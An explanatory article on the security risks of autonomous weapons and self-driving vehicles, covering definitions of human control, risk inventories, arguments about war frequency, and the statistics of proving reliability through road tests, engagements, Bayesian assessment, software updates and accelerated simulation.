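# The Safety of Autonomous Weapons and Self-Driving Vehicles as National Security Risks

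## Why weapons and self-driving vehicles stand out among security uses of AI

Autonomous weapons and self-driving vehicles are machines that use artificial intelligence (AI) to act in the physical world without a person directing each action. An autonomous weapon can select a target and attack it. A self-driving vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes in traffic or across open country. Armed forces also use AI for tasks such as sorting drone footage and forecasting when an engine will need repair. Security analysts set weapons and vehicles apart from these uses because an error in either can kill someone before a person can intervene.

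### Definitions

In January 2023 the US Department of Defense reissued its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023), where "engage" means attack. The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the substance stayed the same.

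The *Defense Primer* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of the US Congress, explains that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what people still do after they switch it on, not on its technical sophistication. A fairly crude weapon can therefore qualify when a very advanced one does not. States have not agreed on a definition for use in international talks.

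A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon in this sense. Its crew may sit thousands of miles away, but they watch through its camera, choose the target and fire. The definition also excludes software that only recommends targets, such as Project Maven, because a human still decides whether to attack. Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, runs algorithms over drone video to mark possible hostile activity, and US forces have used it to identify insurgent targets in Iraq and Syria.

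Writers often describe these arrangements by the person's place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and attacking it. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected. The Congressional Research Service gives "fire and forget" guided missiles as an example. The operator picks the target, and the missile guides itself to it. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Some defences of bases and ships work this way because missiles may arrive too quickly or in too large a number for anyone to approve each shot.

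With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the attack. The standard example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a small aircraft that circles over an area and then crashes into its target. According to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024), the Harpy detects and destroys radars whose exact positions its users did not know at launch, and it can return to base if it finds none.

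The labels are used loosely. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who are neuroscience and machine-learning researchers, complain that "human in the loop" once implied hands-on remote control and now often means a person who presses a "go" button with little insight into what the weapon is doing or why. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person in the loop, a distinction the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out.

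For vehicles, the corresponding distinction is between automated driving and driver assistance. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving without a human driver, at least under its operating conditions, which are the places, weather and traffic for which its makers designed and tested it. A robotaxi that carries passengers around one city is a familiar example. Driver assistance also steers or brakes, sometimes for long stretches, but a human driver must stay attentive and remains in charge.

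Driver assistance and driverless cars may feel identical to a passenger for an hour, but they differ in who can respond when the software makes a mistake. With driver assistance, the person behind the wheel is supposed to catch it, which puts that person roughly on the loop. A driverless car has nobody in that seat, and although its operator may employ staff who give remote assistance when the car meets a situation it cannot resolve, they can do little in the last second before a collision.

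### Their place among the security uses of AI

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020) sorts the military uses of AI under seven headings. Five of them mostly concern information:

- intelligence, where Project Maven belongs
- logistics, for example software that reads sensor data from aircraft engines and predicts when a part needs attention
- operations in computer networks
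- information operations, including forged audio and video
- command and control, where AI may merge reports from many sensors into one picture for commanders

Semiautonomous and autonomous vehicles have a heading of their own, and so do lethal autonomous weapons.

Later publications also treat autonomous weapons separately from AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on emerging technologies lists AI, lethal autonomous weapons, hypersonic weapons and biotechnology as separate technologies. A 2026 article by Army Recognition describes a primer from the same service that includes vehicles among the applications of AI but again lists the weapons separately.

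Less visible uses still make up much of what the US military does with AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists logistics, intelligence analysis, maintenance, planning and personnel management. It also reports a request of $58.5 billion for AI-related investments in fiscal year 2027. The 2020 report put the Pentagon's unclassified AI spending, including autonomy, at $2.5 billion for fiscal year 2021. The two figures probably do not cover the same things, but accounting differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

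US rules also distinguish between vehicles and weapons. The Department of Defense directive does not cover unarmed platforms, however autonomous, so it does not apply to a supply truck that drives itself across a battlefield. It would apply if the truck had a gun and software that aims and fires it, although the driving software may be the same and either truck can run someone over.

### Why analysts single them out

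The most obvious reason is that a software error in these systems can directly cause physical harm. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy, calls lethal autonomous weapons "perhaps the greatest concern" because their effects are irreversible. It contrasts them with systems whose errors would be bad but not lethal, such as an uncrewed casualty evacuation vehicle that wounds its passenger or a decision aid that denies a sailor earned pay. The pay error could be corrected later, but the contrast is one of degree, since bad intelligence software can also get people killed. In that case, though, a human makes a decision between the error and the death, and has at least a chance to catch the error.

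Speed reduces that chance. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service fear that combat between AI systems could move too fast for people to understand and control, and that a weapon out of control would do more damage the faster it operates. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 28 metres every second, so it travels about 56 metres if the driver needs two seconds to notice a mistake and take the wheel.

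Weapons and self-driving vehicles stand out because their mistakes can cause physical harm that no one can undo. Some other security uses of AI are also too fast for a person to supervise. In a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, programs found and repaired software flaws within seconds, a job that usually takes months. But an engineer can usually undo a bad software repair.

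AI systems can fail simultaneously and in the same way, according to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, whose argument the Congressional Research Service reports. A thousand vehicles running the same software share its flaws, whereas people make mistakes one at a time, and their mistakes tend to differ.

Both machines also have to handle situations that nobody can fully list in advance. A chess program only has to deal with chess positions, but a car may encounter a fallen tree or a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road. Battlefields are worse, because a military vehicle may have poor maps, a jammed positioning signal and no road. Commercial developers have mostly built their vehicles for places with reliable satellite positioning, thorough maps and current information on traffic and weather.

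Software that works well on one kind of data can fail on another. The Congressional Research Service cites a language system trained mainly on formal text, such as Wikipedia articles, that could not interpret the informal language of Twitter. Language software has improved greatly since then, but a good average test score still does not show how software will perform in conditions the test left out.

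Some people who encounter an autonomous weapon or vehicle will want it to fail. Researchers with access to the training data and algorithm of one vehicle's image classifier put a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, and the classifier then labelled it a speed limit sign. A team at MIT later got an image classifier to label a picture of machine guns as a helicopter without such access. Attackers might also break into the software. Many computers are vulnerable to intrusion, but an intruder who controls a moving vehicle can injure people with it. If every vehicle of a type has the same weakness, one method of attack may work on all of them.

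The last common reason for singling out weapons and self-driving vehicles is that they share technology. Military and commercial vehicles need software for much the same tasks, such as perceiving their surroundings, recognizing obstacles, combining data from several sensors and planning a route. Commercial companies lead much of the development, and armed forces adapt the results. Weapons use commercial technology too. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the Russian Lancet, a loitering munition used against Ukraine, tracks targets with a Western-built computing module from Nvidia. Shared technology is not dangerous in itself, but it means that improvements and flaws can pass from one field to the other. It is also why people ask whether the much larger body of evidence on cars is relevant to weapons.

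### An inventory of the risks

Lists of reasons like these tend to be short and selective. Stumborg and colleagues at the Center for Naval Analyses, a US government-funded research centre, tried to compile a complete one. They read almost 200 documents by writers both for and against autonomous weapons. They also included material on self-driving cars, facial recognition and software that decides on loans, partly because some of those systems were already in use and had done harm.

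The reading produced 4,641 separate concerns. The team removed duplicates and dropped anything that autonomy does not cause, anything without a legal or ethical side, and anything that nobody could test or act on. That left 565 "risk elements" (the documentation form in the same report gives 559), each in the form of a question that an engineer or a commander could answer, usually with yes or no. The researchers sorted the questions into 13 groups, which they call dimensions:

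- common terms and concepts
- a human who is legally accountable at all times
- the degree of autonomy, and whether users can adjust it
- whether the mission needs autonomy at all
- command and control, including ways to deactivate the system
- the presence of people and objects protected from the use of force
- records of how the system was built and with what data
- records of what the system did in operation
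- teamwork between humans and machines
- the adequacy of testing
- training and education
- the length and geographic extent of the mission
- civil and natural rights, for systems other than lethal weapons

The team refused to rank the elements because, they argue, importance depends on the situation and is poorly measured by how often a concern appears in the literature. The ability to recognize an act of surrender, for example, appeared in only two of the documents, though it is plainly vital in many settings. For the same reason, the total number of concerns does not measure how dangerous a weapon is, and a weapon with fifty open questions could be safer than one with five. The list also does not represent official policy. Some of the military experts who reviewed it objected to entries that contradicted their own organizations' positions, but the researchers kept them.

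It is more useful as a checklist, and much of it would apply to a driverless car with little change. Car regulators also have to ask who is accountable for the vehicle, how to switch it off and whether the tests resemble real driving conditions.

### Would such weapons make war easier to start?

One argument against autonomous weapons would hold even if every question on that checklist had a good answer. Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume for the sake of argument, and optimistically in their view, that the weapons will comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. They still worry that replacing troops with machines makes war an easier choice, because the attacking country loses fewer of its own people and its government therefore suffers less political damage.

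They expect the effect to take two forms. A strong state could invade or intervene in a weak one with less opposition at home, and the weaker side, unable to inflict casualties on the battlefield, might turn to terrorism or assassination. Between states of similar strength, they expect more small clashes, any of which could grow into a wider war. On this view, better engineering makes things worse, because more capable weapons can replace more soldiers.

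The central issue is a trade-off between how deadly each war is and how many wars there are. If autonomous weapons cut the deaths in an average war by 30%, wars would have to become about 43% more frequent to cancel the gain (1 divided by 0.7 is roughly 1.43). Changes in deaths per war and in the frequency of wars are both hard to estimate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues offer historical evidence, writing that over the past century, dominance in a new military technology did not always bring stability and sometimes went with more low-intensity conflict and terrorism.

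That is an analogy, and governments also stay out of wars for reasons other than their own casualties, such as expense and fear of retaliation. According to the Congressional Research Service, however, some analysts expect AI to weaken the link between military power and the size of a country's population or economy. A small country that can defend itself cheaply may then be a less tempting target. The argument about casualties seems strongest for interventions by powerful states against weak ones, where casualties at home can be an important restraint, and much weaker for wars between equals. No similar argument applies to civilian cars.

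### How vehicles come into security debates

Self-driving vehicles are part of these debates partly because they are military equipment. By 2020 all the US armed services were working on semiautonomous or autonomous vehicles, partly to save money. Some analysts estimated that the *Sea Hunter*, an uncrewed ship designed to hunt submarines for months at a time, would cost around $20,000 a day to run, against about $700,000 for a destroyer. On land, the THeMIS, a ground vehicle made by Milrem, has already reached the battlefield in Ukraine. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe it as capable of autonomous targeting as well as support work, so it is both an autonomous weapon and a self-driving vehicle.

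Self-driving military vehicles are harder to test than self-driving cars. A trial on mapped roads with good satellite reception leaves out most of what a ground vehicle will face in war, and the Department of Defense wants armed systems to work against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. Progress on ground vehicles has been uneven. In 2017 the US Army made fully automated convoys over difficult terrain a priority for 2021 to 2030. The Marine Corps had tested a load carrier about the size of a quad bike, but in 2020 it still needed a person with a remote control.

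Civilian vehicles also matter to security. An attacker who takes over a car or deceives its sensors can hurt people without owning a weapon. Self-driving cars also have to record their surroundings, and officials worry about who receives the recordings when the manufacturer is foreign. That concern is behind US limits on Chinese connected cars.

### Risk and failure rate

The case for singling out weapons and vehicles rests on what could go wrong, and does not establish that either machine is more dangerous than the person it replaces. In a 2018 white paper summarized by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less danger to civilians. Supporters of driverless cars make a similar claim about crashes. Settling these disputes requires statistics with defined terms.

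Risk is the probability of a harmful event combined with its severity. In the simplest version one multiplies them:

risk = probability of failure × harm if it fails

Risk depends on both how likely a failure is and how much harm it does, so a scraped bumper every week and a fatal crash every few decades may pose comparable risks, depending on how one weighs a death. The Department of Defense likewise calls for designs that minimize "the probability and consequences of failures".

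A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of use. The usual unit of use for vehicles is the mile, and the natural one for weapons is the engagement, a single attack on a target. If a type of car fails once in a million miles, a fleet that drives two million miles a week should have about two failures a week. A failure rate also needs a stated definition of failure. A false positive, where the system reports an obstacle or target that is not there, may make a car brake unnecessarily or a weapon attack a bus.

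An average failure rate can hide the risk that identical copies will fail together. Suppose a thousand weapons each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking the wrong target. If the failures are independent, there will likely be no more than two wrong attacks, and the chance of ten or more is roughly one in nine million. If instead all the weapons share a flaw triggered by a situation that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising, usually none will fail, but on rare occasions all thousand will. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, but a commander would hardly regard the risks as the same.

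The Congressional Research Service notes that a failure rate acceptable in a civilian product may be far too high for combat, and the reverse can also hold. Failures per mile are also easier to measure than failures per engagement. A fleet of cars adds miles every day in ordinary use, where police and insurers can observe failures. Engagements are rare outside war, and during war the people who could count failures are usually occupied, dead, or on the opposing side.

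## How much testing statistical theory demands

Statisticians treat a mile of driving or a single attack as a trial that either fails or doesn't. The simplest way to show that failures are rare is to run a fixed number of trials without a failure. The tester needs more trials to demonstrate a lower failure rate or to be more confident in the result. For very low failure rates, the number needed exceeds what any realistic test programme could run.

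### The failure-free test

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. A single trial then succeeds with probability 1 − p. Because the probabilities of independent events multiply, n trials in a row all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n.

A poor system can get through a short test by luck. The tester therefore picks a failure rate p that would be unacceptable and makes the test long enough that a system with that rate would rarely pass. If C is the confidence level, the chance of a lucky pass should be 1 − C:

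(1 − p)^n = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the length of the test:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At the usual confidence level of 95%, the top of the fraction is ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, the bottom is very close to −p. So n is roughly 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. It takes about 150 trials without a failure to show that fewer than one trial in 50 fails. Conversely, 600 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 3/600, or 0.5%.

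The 95% means that a system right at the limit would fail at least once in 95 out of 100 such tests. It does not mean that the system being tested has a 95% chance of being good enough.

The test is also difficult for good systems to pass. A system whose true failure rate is half the limit has only about a 22% chance of completing the test without a failure. A developer who wants a 90% chance of passing needs a system whose failure rate is about 1/28 of the limit.

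### Miles for cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organization RAND Corporation, applied this test to driverless cars. In 2013, crashes on US roads killed 32,719 people in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If each mile is a trial, p is 0.0000000109, and the formula requires about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

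The time needed for testing depends heavily on the number of cars. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could drive those miles in six weeks. That distance is manageable for a large commercial fleet, but by the time a company has one, members of the public are already riding in the cars and crossing the road in front of them. As of 2020, Waymo, the best-known robotaxi company, had driven a little over 20 million miles in autonomous mode.

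The required mileage also depends on the confidence level. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components, which would cut the requirement to about 64 million miles. At 99%, it would be about 422 million.

All these figures assume that nobody dies during the test. If driverless cars kill people about as often as human drivers do, testers might instead want to measure the death rate to within, say, 20%. With x deaths on record, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a 20% margin requires 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the fleet of a hundred cars.

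Showing that the cars are better than people is harder still. Suppose their true death rate is 20% below the human one. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a test of 5 billion miles would have only an even chance of detecting the difference. For an 80% chance (statisticians call this the power of the test), the formula is

n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))²

where h is the human rate, r is the cars' rate, and the two numbers in the middle come from the 95% confidence and the 80% power. The answer is about 11 billion miles. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, small improvements are very expensive to prove, and an improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles.

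Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so they need fewer miles:

| Aim of the test, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
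| Rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Even these figures make the test look easier than it is, because they treat the human benchmark as fixed and known. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many minor crashes go unreported. The benchmark also includes motorcycles, whose death rate per mile is about 20 times the average. Without them, the human rate would be lower, and self-driving cars would have to drive further to demonstrate that they match it. A smaller problem is that counting deaths individually treats them as independent, when a single crash may kill a whole family.

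### Engagements for weapons

The same formula works for a weapon if each engagement is a trial and a failure is an attack on the wrong object. Testers need 299 engagements without a failure to show at 95% confidence that the weapon attacks the wrong object in fewer than 1% of engagements, and 2,995 to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

These numbers are much smaller than 275 million miles because the limits are much looser. A weapon that just met the 1% limit would attack the wrong target in about 1% of engagements, and that error rate per engagement is nearly a million times the human death rate per mile. Trials are also expensive. A loitering munition that crashes into its target can be used only once, so 299 complete trials use up 299 munitions and the targets they hit.

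The choice of test targets matters as much as the number of trials. If all 299 targets are enemy tanks on an empty range, the trials don't test whether the weapon would attack a bus, so testers need trials with buses. A weapon can also err by ignoring a real target, which requires separate trials. Adjusting the weapon to make one error rarer will often make the other more common.

### When something fails

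With one failure on the record, the tester has to ask how likely a bad system would be to produce no failures or one. The equation gains a term:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 1 − C

The first term is the chance of no failures, and the second is the chance of exactly one. Allowing one failure raises the number of engagements required from 299 to 473 for the 1% limit, and from 2,995 to about 4,740 for the 0.1% limit. For cars held to the death rate of human drivers, the distance required rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The approximation 3/p becomes 4.7/p with one failure and 6.3/p with two.

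Testers have to choose these rules before they start. Suppose an army plans 299 engagements, sees one error and then decides to go on to 473. A weapon with a true error rate of 1% can now pass either by making no errors in the first 299 engagements or by making one there and none in the next 174. Its chance of passing is about 7.6%, not 5%, and each further extension would raise it.

### The limits described in 1993

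Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before anyone tested driverless cars in large numbers. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Software that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would expect to wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

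Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined a popular way around the problem, in which programmers repeatedly find a bug, fix it and test again, and a statistical model extrapolates the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 as the programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

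Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Nearly twelve times as much testing increased the program's reliability less than fourfold, because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first and fixing later ones improves reliability less.

Littlewood and Strigini's best-known result concerns software that has never failed. If an observer starts with no opinion about its reliability and sees it run for t hours without failure, they should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. A thousand failure-free hours therefore justify very little confidence about the next million, and an even chance of a billion would require having already observed a billion. Anyone who wants such an assurance from a short test must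 have most of that confidence before testing, and Littlewood and Strigini insist that this prior confidence needs a scientific foundation.

How far this applies to cars and weapons depends on the failure rate that must be proved. Assuming a speed of 25 miles per hour, human driving results in about one death per 3.7 million hours. That is about 270 times the rate often demanded of airliner systems, which is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. It lies just outside the range that Butler and Finelli call "ultrareliability", so a very large fleet can demonstrate it. A limit of 1% or 0.1% per engagement for a weapon is far outside that range. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because the sophisticated technology needed against the enemy conflicts with the simple designs needed to protect against the system's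 own faults.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that their 1993 argument had not set a fixed numerical limit, though later readers sometimes treated it as if it had. They said the limit depends on the system, what is already known about its type, and how much testing somebody will pay for. They also accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but said these raised new doubts about whether the test set-up is right.

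### Bringing in other evidence

Engineers usually know something about a car's safety before they road-test it, because they have inspected its design and run it in simulation. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results. It treats the failure rate as an unknown quantity and assigns a probability to each possible value. The probabilities before the test are called the prior, and the test results update them to give the posterior. The posterior can support a direct claim, such as a 95% probability that the car's failure rate is lower than that of human drivers.

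The weak point is the prior. When failures are rare or absent, two reasonable-looking priors can lead to very different conclusions, and an assessor who picks a convenient curve may be adding assumptions without noticing. The reply from Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, is a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor does not supply a whole curve, only two things that he or she can defend:

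- the probability that the car already meets its engineering goal, a failure rate the developers aimed for
- a floor, meaning a rate that no car could beat because, for example, a tyre may burst

Many priors fit those two statements. The method searches all of them for the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. When the test has no failures, that worst case is easy to picture. All the optimistic belief sits exactly at the goal g, no better, and all the doubt sits just above the limit p, where a bad car is hardest to expose. The calculation then reduces to odds:

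odds after the test = odds before the test × e^((p − g) × n)

Zhao and colleagues set a goal of a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure before testing that the car meets this goal, which is odds of 9 to 1. To reach 95% after testing, or 19 to 1, the odds have to be multiplied by only about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor starts at 10%, or 1 to 9, the odds have to be multiplied by 171, which takes 476 million miles. An assessor who starts at even odds needs about 273 million, almost the same as in the RAND calculation.

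For a weapon with a limit of 1% and a goal of 0.01%, the strong prior reduces the number of test engagements required from 299 to 76, while the weak prior raises it to 517.

The saving depends on the 90% being justified, which a track record could do. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successful projects in n attempts, someone who began with no opinion should give the next project a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight earlier cars that all met the goal would justify 90%. But showing by driving alone that any one of those cars met a goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers would take about 27 billion clean miles.

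Zhao and colleagues put more hope in the car's design. A simple safety subsystem that stops the car when the main software does something dangerous might not need machine learning, and engineers could then check it with conventional methods. This approach seems more promising, though someone still has to show that the subsystem recognizes danger. A developer without such a subsystem has much less justification for a strong prior. The method also cannot support a claim that the car is safer than the engineering goal, however many miles it drives without incident.

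A failure during testing raises the required mileage much more under the conservative calculation than under the classical one. With the same strong prior and the same limit, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion, using Zhao and colleagues' floor of one death per million billion miles. The increase is this large because the worst-case prior now assumes that a good car would be nearly perfect. A death would be almost impossible with such a car, so one death is strong evidence that the car is bad. A floor a thousand times higher would lower the requirement to about 920 million miles.

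*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reports a more extreme version of this. It studies software that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes, and that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Many records count failures without listing their type. An assessor who uses such a record may conclude that some further failure-free operation will restore 95% confidence after a failure. Once the types are included, the worst case can be that no amount of failure-free operation restores it. This happens when the assessor's prior allows for software that never makes one of the two errors, and the software then makes that error. Evidence that both errors have some minimum rate prevents this, although restoring confidence may still take a thousand times more failure-free operation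 than the less detailed record suggests.

### Testing the assumptions

The calculations so far all assume a constant failure rate, independent trials, test conditions like those of real use, and software that stays the same, but none of these assumptions holds exactly for a car or a weapon.

A car's failure rate changes with the hour, the weather and the road. An average over many conditions can still be useful if the test includes them in the right proportions. But if the rate also drifts over time, a single average no longer describes the system, and Butler and Finelli point out that each period of interest would need a separate test.

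Trials that resemble one another are not independent. Suppose an army runs its 299 engagements as about 30 different set-ups, each repeated ten times, and whether the weapon makes an error depends only on the set-up. The army has in effect run about 30 trials, and 30 trials without an error support only a claim that the error rate is below about 9.5%. Testing cars on the same few streets creates a milder form of the same problem.

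Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, did not assume that trials are independent, and let the chance of a failure depend on the result of the previous trial. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that if the assessor has even some doubt about independence, confidence in the software can, in the worst case, first rise with the number of trials without a failure and later fall, eventually towards zero. This happens because a very long run without a failure may be a sign that conditions have stayed easy, and even unreliable software could survive easy conditions.

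The most serious difficulty in testing weapons is that conditions in war may differ from those in the tests. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody could test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another, because there was no measure of how stressful an environment is for software. Suppose a weapon misidentifies 0.5% of targets by day and 10% at night. Daytime tests would put its error rate below 1%, but if a fifth of its engagements in war happen at night, the real rate is 2.4%. More daytime trials would estimate the daytime rate more precisely but would not reveal this difference. A car company can record where and when its customers travel and test in those conditions, but an army has to guess what its next war will look like, and its enemy has reason to create conditions it did not expect.

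### What a software update does to the record

Strictly, a clean record applies only to the software version that produced it. If an update could have changed anything that matters, the mile count restarts at zero. A fleet of 10,000 cars needs about six and a half weeks to drive 275 million miles at the speeds RAND assumed, so a company that releases a significant update every month would never complete the test on any version.

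Littlewood and Strigini warned that the harm from a bad repair has no upper limit. A change of a few lines may introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and the only way they saw to gain confidence in the repair was to run the new software for a long time without a failure. This is a reason to throw away the whole record after an update, even though that looks wasteful when most updates are meant to improve safety.

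Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an old version's record can carry over to a new one. The assessor states how likely it is that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, and the method again finds the worst case consistent with that estimate. For cars, the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. The same formula works for the weapon with the 1% limit after 76 clean engagements.

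| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New clean miles needed | New clean engagements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 20 |
| 80% | 170 million | 192 |

Even if the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the new version must drive more than a quarter of the miles in the original test. At 80%, it needs far more driving than the old version did, even though the assessor knows more than before. This is because the old car's requirement of 69 million miles relied on a 90% belief that it met its engineering goal. The assessor has no such direct belief about the new version, only the comparison with the old. In the worst case, the old car was extremely safe and the update made it worse, and the old car's clean miles do nothing to rule that out. Zhao and colleagues apply the same figures to a car that moves to a new city,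 where the question is whether the new roads are no harder than the old ones.

Much therefore depends on whether anyone can justifiably be 99% sure that an update is harmless. That confidence is reasonable for a small change to the seat heating, but probably not for a retrained vision system, because retraining can change its response to almost any scene. Testing the update before release can raise confidence, and *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) addresses which tests to run first when time is short (CPSs are machines under computer control). The calculation requires a figure for how well a given set of such tests predicts that an update is harmless, and nobody seems to have established one.

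Some companies and analysts prefer to look at the trend across software versions. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted growth models to Waymo's disengagements (occasions when a human driver takes over) during 51 months in which the company kept updating its software. They found the models helpful for planning tests, but in their 2020 paper they argue against using the same trend to decide whether a car is safe. A falling number of takeovers is encouraging, but each update creates a different program, and the next one may not follow the trend.

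Another response is to limit the risk while there is little evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini in which a company first releases a few cars, claims only that they will probably get through a short period without an accident, and adds more cars as the clean record grows. This fits the 1993 result about even odds quite well, since the company never counts on much more accident-free driving than it has already observed. After a significant update, the company would presumably have to go back to a smaller fleet.

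Research from 2026 has not removed the problem. Salako and Muhammad state that their results hold only between significant software updates, unless the assessor models the change. Outsiders often cannot tell when such an update took place. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance for driverless cars, uses 648 US crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026 that contain only three different software version labels. The reports do not show smaller updates within a version. The federal file they come from also does not record miles driven, so it cannot by itself give a failure rate for even the three versions it names.

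## Simulation and test ranges

A simulator can run thousands of virtual cars at once without putting anyone at risk. That makes 275 million miles far easier to drive, but nearly all of those miles would still be uneventful. Engineers therefore make dangerous situations more frequent in the simulator than on the road, then correct the results for the difference.

### Making rare crashes frequent

Suppose a car crashes in one of every million simulated trips. The relative error again depends on the number of crashes. It is about 1/√x for x crashes, without the factor of 1.96 for 95% confidence, so an error of 10% requires 100 crashes, or 100 million trips.

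A statistical technique called importance sampling reduces the number of simulated trips needed to estimate a rare crash rate. Suppose a car crashes only when another driver suddenly cuts in, which happens on one trip in 10,000, and the car fails to avoid one cut-in in 100. The car then crashes once in a million trips, so it would take about 100 million trips to observe 100 crashes, enough to estimate the rate with about 10% error. If the simulator forces a cut-in on every trip, the car crashes once in 100 trips, and 10,000 trips produce the same number of crashes. Because this makes cut-ins 10,000 times too frequent, each crash counts as only 1/10,000 of a crash, which gives the correct estimate of one in a million.

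In general, each trip gets a weight:

weight = probability of the trip in real traffic / probability of the trip in the simulator

This example is an ideal case, because all the crashes have the same cause and the same weight. Suppose a tenth of crashes happen when the car hits debris and nobody has cut in. A simulator that forces a cut-in on every trip can't produce those crashes. A careful tester might add 10,000 natural trips, which doubles the total to 20,000, but those trips have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including a debris crash. Nearly every test would therefore put the crash rate near 0.9 in a million. The rare test that did include a debris crash would put the rate near 100 in a million, because that crash would have a weight of about 2 and the others only 1/5,000. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many tests would be correct, but a developer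 may run the test only once.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Real crashes rarely have one trigger that a programmer can switch on. Danger may build over several seconds from the moves of several drivers. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023, *Nature*) trained a neural network to choose which moves simulated drivers should be forced to make. Later work on accelerated testing builds on this study.

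The simulation starts from ordinary traffic based on recordings of real driving. Most of the time, the virtual vehicles around the tested car behave like the recorded drivers. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of these vehicles do something dangerous, such as cut in, with a probability it has learned. The program calculates a weight for each moment and multiplies these weights to get the weight of the whole trip.

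The network learned through reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving a score based on how much it reduced the uncertainty in the final crash rate. If it had been scored only for causing crashes, it could have kept repeating one easy type of crash.

Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't work because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the network no information about crashes, a problem the researchers call the "curse of rarity". They deleted the moments from which no crash could soon follow and trained the network on the rest, which is why they call the method "dense". In one experiment, where the network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and was trained to cause as many crashes as possible, they deleted 99.3% of the moments. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining 0.7%, while a network trained on all the data did not.

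The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
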